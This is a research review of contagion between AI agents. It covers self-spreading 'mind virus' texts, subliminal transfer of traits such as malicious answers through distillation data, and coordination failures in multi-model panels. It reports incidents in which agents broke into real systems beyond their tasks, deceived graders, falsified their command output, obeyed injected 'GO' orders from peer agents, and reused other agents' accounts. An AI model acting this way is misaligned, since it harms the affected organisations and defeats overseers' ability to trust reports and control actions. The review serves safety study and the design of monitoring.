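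Agents also varied widely around this average. In the groups of 30 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents infected early on passed the virus to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and R then fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. But 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the agent in its group whose files were read by the most others. Checking the most widely read files first could therefore limit the spread more than checking the same number at random.

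### How large the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Creating one takes a lot of work, and it may not spread on another model or in another setting. An attacker often has an easier option, such as taking over one agent to reach the computer it shares with the others, or flooding a social network with posts. Harmful texts also have to get past safety training that developers are already strengthening against other attacks.

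The researchers' test in a more realistic setting supports this. They built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to develop texts that would spread through its posts. Some texts infected a first agent, but none infected a second, because agents treated posts as untrusted and mixed the message with everything else they had read. They got one text to spread reasonably well on Gemini 3 Flash, at about 60% for a single hop, by having an installation script overwrite the agent's personality file. Like an ordinary computer virus, this method doesn't rely on the agent to copy the text faithfully.

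The main reason to expect worse is that larger networks give texts more chances to change, and the versions that spread best will multiply. The researchers saw this on a small scale when they ran the four action texts through 20 hops, and some surviving altered versions of two texts were more infectious than the originals. Some of these versions credited a named agent as the source, and others softened the commands. If such a version reached a large share of a network, the operators might have to reset most of the infected agents at once to keep it from returning.

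This kind of selection favours the parts of a text that spread, which may not be the harmful parts. The ideologies that changed along the chain mostly became milder, and a softened command may spread better because it requires less of the agent. R also has to stay near or above 1 long enough for a text to change, and the warning prevented that in these tests. The 20-hop runs were also artificial, because the researchers deleted every file except the personality file after each meeting.

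The results of *Share-Borne AI Virus* are harder to reconcile with a limited risk, because R was above 1 for all four models during ordinary file sharing. But the main attack depended on a server to restore the text, and blocking connections to unknown addresses would prevent that. The risk therefore seems limited for ideas that spread by persuasion alone, but this conclusion is less secure where software does part of the copying, because an agent can then pass on a text intact without agreeing with it or remembering much of it.

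## Traits carried by text that does not mention them

The influences described so far work through text in the receiver's context. Distillation changes the receiver's weights, by training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers use it to build smaller models, pass on particular skills and produce training data, so they want the student to imitate the teacher. But the student may also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on and that a reader could not find in the training text.

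*Contagious Fingerprints* reports a possible example, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. These conversations contained no earlier replies from another model, so the habit probably comes from DeepSeek's weights. This does not prove that its developer trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, because a model could also learn from the many ChatGPT transcripts and articles on the web that ChatGPT is the most likely name for an AI assistant. A model's stated identity is also easy to change. In the same study, a system prompt was enough to make every cheap substitute claim to be the model that the customer had paid for.

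Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control what the student reads.

### Lists of numbers from a teacher that loves owls

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to tell one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and software discarded any reply that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, the student, on thousands of these lists without the owl prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls far more often than the original model did.

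Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning, although Cloud and colleagues found it strongest with numbers. A teacher can also pass on a preference it acquired through fine-tuning rather than from a system prompt.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two small open models. They also used a teacher whose system prompt made it malicious and counted how often its students gave misaligned answers. The table shows how often each trait appeared before and after training on number lists.

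| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Malicious answers | 0% | 29.5% | 0% | 0.6% |

The animal results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for Qwen and whales. Studies of the same Llama model also disagree. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), the student models named the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe had searched for the training settings that worked best, and the effect seems to depend heavily on such settings.

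The "before" columns describe untrained models, so they can't rule out that training on any list of numbers changes a model's favourite animal. In a second experiment that helps address this, Liu and colleagues trained students on lists from owl-loving teachers in three model families and measured how often each student preferred owls.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
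| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Every student trained on number lists from a teacher that preferred owls, but a student's own preference for owls rose clearly only when it was the same model as the teacher. The difference was starker for malicious answers. A Qwen student gave them 45.2% of the time after training on lists from a malicious Qwen teacher, but less than 1% of the time after training on lists from the other two teachers, so the numbers alone were not the cause. Cloud and colleagues had already found that traits mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student derived from different base models.

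### How numbers can contain a preference

A system prompt about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. Liu and colleagues measured this with a gap for each list:

gap = log P(list | owl prompt) − average log P(list | neutral prompts)

A positive gap means the teacher is more likely to produce the list with the owl prompt than without it. Some of the owl-loving teacher's lists have negative gaps, but their average gap can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average is zero only if the prompt has no effect on the numbers.

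A single list contains very little of this signal. Its gap barely predicted how one training step on it would move the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers sorted lists into groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the group's average gap correlated with its student's movement at 0.77 to 0.85. Filtering out a few suspicious lists would do little, because the trait accumulates from many lists that look harmless.

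The link between owls and particular numbers may be an accident of a model's weights. A student can decode an accidental link only if its own weights contain the same accident, whereas a student from any model family could in principle learn a meaningful one. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the links are accidental by adding random noise to the original model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which fits with accidental links.

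### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, does not move the student away from the teacher.

A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Both models start with weights θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On some input, such as a request for numbers, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. The student then takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

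student's step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two models' steps shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the teacher took its step to reduce some error, such as failing to name owls, the student's step will not increase that error, as long as both steps are small. This holds whatever the input is about. The student gains nothing only if JΔ is zero, which means that the teacher's new trait did not change its outputs on that input.

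A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, shows why a trait may not transfer when the teacher and student don't share a starting point. Suppose raising a makes the model more likely to answer "owl", and its output on the number task is a + 2b. The teacher raises a by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.1. A student with the same design matches that rise by raising both a and b, which also makes it more likely to answer "owl". In a student from another family, the output might be 2b − a. To produce the same rise, that student would raise b and lower a, which would make it less likely to answer "owl".

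*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the theorem as a local result, which guarantees the direction of the student's first training step but not of the thousands that follow. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and had three more with no assigned meaning. The student trained only to match those three, on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

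The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, though on average they were almost at right angles to that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed only the component in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This small but steady component therefore caused nearly all of the gain in digit recognition. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derived and confirmed two further predictions for this kind of classifier: more spare outputs pass on more of the skill, and random noise works better than real images.

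In language models, Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. They measured how the teacher's system prompt shifts its activations on average, and found that training shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its number lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. The direction also helps predict which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to the original model's activations did not produce a preference for the animal, and students did not learn the preference from number lists either. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them fails.

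Hadley and Gultepe found such a match only for teachers they had biased by adding a direction to the activations, not for teachers with a system prompt. They may have looked for the wrong direction, because they derived it from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the teacher's own prompt. But they also failed to reproduce the prompted teachers' effect by training a single direction on the number lists, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

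### Results that narrow the finding

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

In low-rank training, the rank r limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The cat trait transferred best at rank 8 and the eagle trait at rank 64. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

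LoRA may not be essential, though. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is usually absent when training can freely change all the weights, but that penalties that limit the change can bring it back. A student limited in this way may have to match the numbers with one simple change, and the simplest one available may be the change that the teacher's prompt made. This matters because such penalties are a natural precaution against side effects. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models also acquired traits reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

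The trait can also depend on the text that surrounds the training data, such as the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The students named wolves up to 98% of the time with that prompt, but at most 1% of the time with Qwen's default prompt. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the one in training could miss such a trait.

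Complex traits seem to transfer less easily. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the version with a system prompt produced a meaningful effect in one of four models, and it did not transfer the claim that AI is superior to humans.

A teacher model may pass on a subject to its student without passing on its attitude to that subject. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared students of teachers that loved cats with students of teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students of the cat-hating teachers had apparently learned to mention cats. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time after a teacher that loved it and 3% after one that hated it. A rise in "owl"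 answers is therefore poor evidence that a value has passed. The malicious answers are better evidence because they show changed behaviour on questions unrelated to numbers.

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested how much data such a change in behavior requires. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements, and another to correct them. They then trained the second copy on number lists written by the first. With about 250 lists, its rate of agreeing with users jumped to about 94%, and the rate stayed near that level with more lists. Models trained on lists from the original GPT-2 stayed close to it on measures such as truthfulness and helpfulness, while those trained on the agreeing copy's lists moved away from it.

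The location of the jump is imprecise because the researchers tested 100 lists and then 250, but nothing in between. They also scored answers by similarity to reference texts, which may count a damaged answer as an agreeable one. Even so, the two models had already been trained in opposite directions from a shared ancestor, so transfer may not require an identical starting point.

### Results that widen it

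Other experiments use data with meaningful content, none of which names the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on records of an agent at work, after removing unsafe actions and telltale keywords. The students still inherited the teacher's preference for an unsafe type of action. Liu and colleagues describe this as transfer between model families, which rarely happens with number lists.

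Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a hidden liking for a person, country or religion could also pass between model families through ordinary short answers, even after filters had removed the detectable references to it. A bias may also spread without the teacher model writing any text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that uses a biased model's probabilities to select examples from an existing set of better and worse answers. Training on the selected examples passed the bias to different student models.

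The difference probably arises because all language models learn the meanings of answers, actions and choices in similar ways, whereas the accidental link between owls and a number exists only in one model family. A teacher can favour one side through word choice or emphasis across thousands of answers, and a student from any family can learn that bias even if it is too slight in each answer for a filter to catch.

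### A number that stands for lions

A hidden association can also influence a model without training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find ones that change a model's favourite animal when its system prompt tells it to love the number. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to love 613, for example, made it more likely to answer "lion".

The researchers then connected six Qwen agents in a chain. The first had the number in its system prompt, and the user asked it to spread its love of the number. Each agent wrote a message to the next. The researchers excluded conversations that mentioned the target animal, which were under 1% of the total. Afterwards they asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal, and repeated the procedure for 20 conversations.

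Talking about any number changed the agents' answers, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. The table shows how many times as often, on average, agents named an animal when the conversation was about one of the ten numbers chosen for that animal.

| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
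| Lion | 20 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The bias weakened along the chain but often persisted. It was statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the last. Results were similar in a two-way chain, where replies travelled back to the first agent. They were also similar with Llama-3.1-8B, when the researchers measured the probability of each animal's name.

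These ratios can make the effect look larger than it is. With the strongest number, the first agent named lions about 1,386 times as often as a Qwen model that had not taken part in any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100%, that model must have named lions in fewer than 0.08% of its answers. The last agent named them 9.4 times as often as that model, which is still fewer than 1% of its answers.

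To test for more harmful effects, Weckbecker and colleagues gave three Qwen agents 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared the ten numbers that had most raised the first agent's accuracy with the ten that had most lowered it. After the conversation, the first agent averaged 71.8% with the first set and 70.8% with the second, and the third agent averaged 74.2% and 73.8%. These gaps are statistically significant but tiny. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about a number lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number did.

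The number passed openly from agent to agent, as in the experiments on overt persuasion. Only its link with lions was hidden, and the researchers expect that link to exist only in agents that run on the same model. An agent from another model family could pass on the enthusiasm for 613 without becoming more likely to name lions. Other hidden cues may be less specific to one model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found in *Model Hypnosis* that many weak and seemingly irrelevant details in a prompt can together control a model's answer, and that such prompts often work on other models.

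### Which systems need a shared ancestor

The risk that unrelated data will pass on a trait is greatest when a company trains a new model on the outputs of an older model with the same base, particularly if it uses low-rank fine-tuning. Reading or filtering the data then offers little protection. Many companies fine-tune the same few open models, so two products may share a base model without buyers knowing it.

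Some defences target the student model instead of the data. Liu and colleagues penalised movement along the trait's direction during training, which cut malicious answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. This method requires the developer to know which trait to guard against. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait of nearly every student by examining how its weights had changed, but this requires the original weights for comparison.

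A model can pick up traits from the meaning or style of another model's text even if the two have no shared ancestor. If the council's assistant were trained on planning summaries from another company's model, it probably wouldn't pick up that model's preference for owls, but it could learn its habit of opening with the objections. Pasting a summary into the assistant's context can have a similar effect without any training.

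A developer who finds an unexpected trait in a distilled model can look for its source by training a second student, from an unrelated base model, on the same data. If only the first student has the trait, the data probably contain a signal specific to the teacher's model family, and changing the base model may be enough to avoid the trait. If both students have it, and neither had it before training, the source is more likely to be a pattern that any model can learn, so the developer would need different data.

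## What has been seen in deployed systems

Outside designed experiments, two cybersecurity tests from the summer of 2026 give the most detailed evidence of agents influencing each other. In both, agents that should have worked separately found each other's messages on real systems. The testers had left out some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Nobody randomly chose which agents would read the messages, so neither test has a proper control group.

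### A message board among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but two of its staff members revealed in an August talk at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated (SC Media, *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account three weeks later.

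Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

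Agents were already leaving messages before the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a missing file and left a note in a shared software repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own.

OpenAI wiped this first board in early July when it rebuilt the repository after an outage, and agents set up another within days. They had no text from the old board to read, so it can't have influenced them through context. The old board could still have influenced them through the weights, because OpenAI had trained the research model while that board existed. Training had also rewarded improvised communication in some cases. OpenAI believes the habit began when models generalised from training with an official tool for working with other agents.

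### Agents that were already cheating

Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have persuaded them easily because they justified what the agents were already doing. OpenAI's figures fit this argument. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, they came up about 47 times as often as the other tasks. Hundreds of copies of one model, each stuck on a task it can't solve, could well start cheating in similar ways without any contact with each other.

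The timing of the attack is harder to explain this way. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. The share taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent had shown that a way in worked and another had posted a copy of the method. The agents' model and tasks had not changed, so they probably switched targets because of what they read on the board, although some took part only briefly. As in the experiments on copied cheats, the post gave agents both a method and a sign that others approved of using it.

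To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
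| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. None of the categories covers following other agents' example, but one agent gave that reason after noting that the attack was outside its task: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent mentioned the impossible task first, so even it had a reason that did not depend on its peers.

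The table probably understates the board's influence, because the most common reason rested partly on a false belief that agents passed on there. Most had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. They thought the grader would also check how they had got it, and hoped to learn how to fool that check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one. Some agents had picked up this belief from the public paper about ExploitGym, but others could read it on the board. The board's founder told a new agent with the same task that the grader was strict, and the new agent went on to direct much of the work on deceiving the grader.

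### Orders, sacrifice and restraint

OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misconduct behind the incident. One agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would cause unauthorised harm. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The post had no authority over the first agent, so it was a prompt injection. Wijk and colleagues also found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with the newcomer described above.

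Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the others learn about the grader. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it would be giving up its chance to pass. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is better evidence of influence than the attack itself, because an agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had little reason to agree. But this agent already doubted that it could pass, and its training may have made it unusually willing to help other agents. The investigators could not determine how the experiment went.

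Messages could also hold agents back. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. A few agents read the board and refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

None of this shows that the agents acquired new values from each other. Nobody tested them on unrelated tasks after removing the messages, and many offered help so soon after finding the board that their willingness to help may have come from training.

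The incident is also a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary products. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

### Habits that agents copied or reinvented

The board's customs show how easy it is to confuse copying with separate invention. On 9 July, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, struggling with the number of messages on the main board, created its own mailbox. Wijk and colleagues believe it came up with the idea independently. Later, a third agent made a mailbox, and about seven minutes afterwards a fourth inspected it and decided to use "this new convention".

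The agents' reasoning shows at least two separate inventions of the idea and one clear case of copying. The list of folders and their dates alone would make it look as if the idea had spread from the first agent. Similarly, the founder of the main board did not know that some of the agents had started a different one about five hours earlier.

A new method may spread among agents only if its inventor makes it easy to use. At least three agents appear to have independently worked out how to falsify the recorded output of their own commands, but other agents did not adopt their methods. Another agent then posted a ready-made version, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified their output. The investigators had to estimate when these events happened, so the order could be wrong.

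Even an odd detail is not always a sign of copying. Nearly every message on the board began with "zz". The tool that agents used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put a message at the top, and several copies of one model could have thought of that independently.

A simple ratio expresses how much a shared choice tells us:

strength of evidence = P(same choice if copied) / P(same choice if made separately)

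If copying always reproduces a choice, it makes that choice only twice as likely when the model already makes it half the time alone, but 100 times as likely when the model makes it alone once in a hundred runs. Researchers can estimate how often the model makes the choice alone by running it many times in isolation, on the same task and with the same tools.

### The models that read the evidence

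The investigation also gave an example of framing passing between models. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript".

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues judged the summary substantially misleading. When they had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

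Here, as in the housing example, information passed from the agent's transcript to Sol and then to a human reader. Imitation is a plausible explanation, but Sol might describe any agent charitably, and Sol agents had themselves taken part in the attack. Giving Sol a neutral retelling of the same events would help to separate these explanations. The investigators warn that Sol's summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better and their teamwork more impressive than they were, and this warning applies to some of the evidence above.

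### Mythos 5 agents that found each other's accounts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case of the same kind. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

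One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. According to NeuralTrust's account of AISI's findings, some of the later agents thought they had found a competitor, while others recognised another copy of themselves. One wrote ground rules for the agents sharing the account.

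Noqta (2026) reports that the Sol run also reused access that another agent had left exposed. All the other runs with unauthorised actions involved Mythos 5, so the access probably came from a Mythos agent. If so, a resource passed between models from different companies, but an agent can use another's account without adopting its aims or style.

Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models. These differences suggest a common cause, which may be that Mythos 5 was more inclined to act this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

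Contact between the agents also makes these percentages less reliable. AISI writes that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If later agents acted partly because of what that agent had left behind, the nine Mythos runs are not independent observations, and the true rate for agents that have no contact with each other could be much lower. A first check would be to compare Mythos runs that ended before the first message with runs that started after it.

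### What a log would have to contain

Contagion depends on what agents read, so a useful log would record every message each agent opened, and when. Most logs instead record what agents write. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent checked the clock. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by much more, including one by about nine hours. An error that large could make it appear that an agent invented a mailbox it had actually copied.

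The log would also need to cover agents that never saw the messages. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but nearly all of the investigators' transcripts came from agents that had used the board. With records of others that had the same model, task and budget, they could have estimated

contagion ≈ change among readers − change among non-readers over the same period

In an invented example, the share of agents breaking a rule rises after a post from 30% to 80% among its readers, and from 25% to 45% among similar agents that never read it. The estimated effect of reading the post is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. The subtraction removes causes that affect both groups equally, such as a tool that stops working. It doesn't remove the effect of persistence if more persistent agents are both more likely to find the board and quicker to break rules as time runs out. Only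 an operator could rule that out, by delaying messages to a random half of the agents.

Logs should also include agents' private reasoning, which EDRM's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* (2026) distinguishes from the messages agents write for others to read. But an agent can be wrong about why something happened. The agent that started the main message board at OpenAI apparently thought the other agents had all discovered messaging at the same moment, when many of them were responding to its first post.

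On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, researchers would also need to know what people had told the agents to do. If two agents post about the same theme, one may have copied the other, their owners may have asked for it, or the agents may share a model or a default personality file. Shared vocabulary is especially weak evidence of copying because, as in *Mind Viruses*, it can come from the models' own habits. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a log of each agent's model, files and instructions from its owner, as well as the posts it had read before writing its own.

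## Designing systems made of several models

Developers often use several models for one task so that each can catch the others' mistakes. This works only if the models can disagree, and models that read each other's text tend to stop disagreeing. A developer can limit the problem by choosing which models to combine, what each one reads and when it has to commit to an answer.

### How quickly a group loses its disagreements

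Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much disagreement disappears because agents talk to each other and how much would disappear anyway. Groups of 25 agents, all running on the same small open model, played people such as nurses and accountants. They discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds, with equal numbers starting on each side. Another model scored each message from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The researchers also ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier messages, and calculated

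loss due to contact = final variance alone − final variance in the group

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variance than the same agents did alone. On average, variance fell from 0.573 to 0.113 in groups and to 0.324 alone, so about half of the drop in groups would have happened without contact between agents. The prompts may explain some of the drop among solo agents, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their position.

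The groups rarely converged on a neutral position. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one. Under DeGroot's averaging model, these balanced groups would have ended near neutral. A default in the language model may therefore have moved them to one side, but Fadel and colleagues did not test this.

Of three prompt-based methods tested for slowing the convergence, the most effective removed names from the other agents' arguments, merged near-duplicates and brought back arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. Each agent then answered twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and its position changed only if both answers moved it in the same direction. Agents that had stopped changing also had to respond to an argument for the opposite side. The method doubled final variance to 0.226, but it mostly delayed the convergence by about one round. The gain may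 be overstated, because the model that scored the messages also helped to decide which changes to accept.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Reviewers that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The formula used earlier for ten judges shows how much this reduces the value of a panel. If each of n reviewers has errors with variance v, and every pair of reviewers has an error correlation of r, then

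variance of the average error = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For m independent reviewers, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five reviewers with a correlation of r = 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones (5 / 3.4). Adding more reviewers with the same correlation cannot raise this above about 1.7 (1 / r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel's majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though a developer would have to know in advance which judge was best.

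Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Identical agents also tend to act alike, so a decision that would be harmless from one agent can overload a system when every copy makes it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 of which named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

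The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

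Differences in capability mattered more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one averaged 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, so the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Models with different brand names can make the same errors, or even share a base model, so a developer would need to measure both accuracy and correlation on cases with known answers.

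### Voting before discussion

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. After the models read each other's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Before the discussion, disagreement among the judges had flagged about two-thirds of the panel's errors. Two rounds after that first exchange, it flagged none, because every wrong decision was unanimous.

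Shu also tested an outside check, which ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and replaced one judge's vote with the result. Across 2,037 replacements, this corrected the panel's decision eight times before the discussion and never afterwards. One vote can change a majority only when the panel is almost evenly split, and the panel was rarely that divided after the discussion.

Most of this convergence did not depend on the other judges. Asking the judges to reconsider produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them the others' verdicts without reasons brought it to 91.5%. Keeping judges apart is therefore not enough to prevent convergence if the system asks them to think again before it records their votes. These figures exclude programs for which any judge gave an unreadable answer, and those were often the most disputed.

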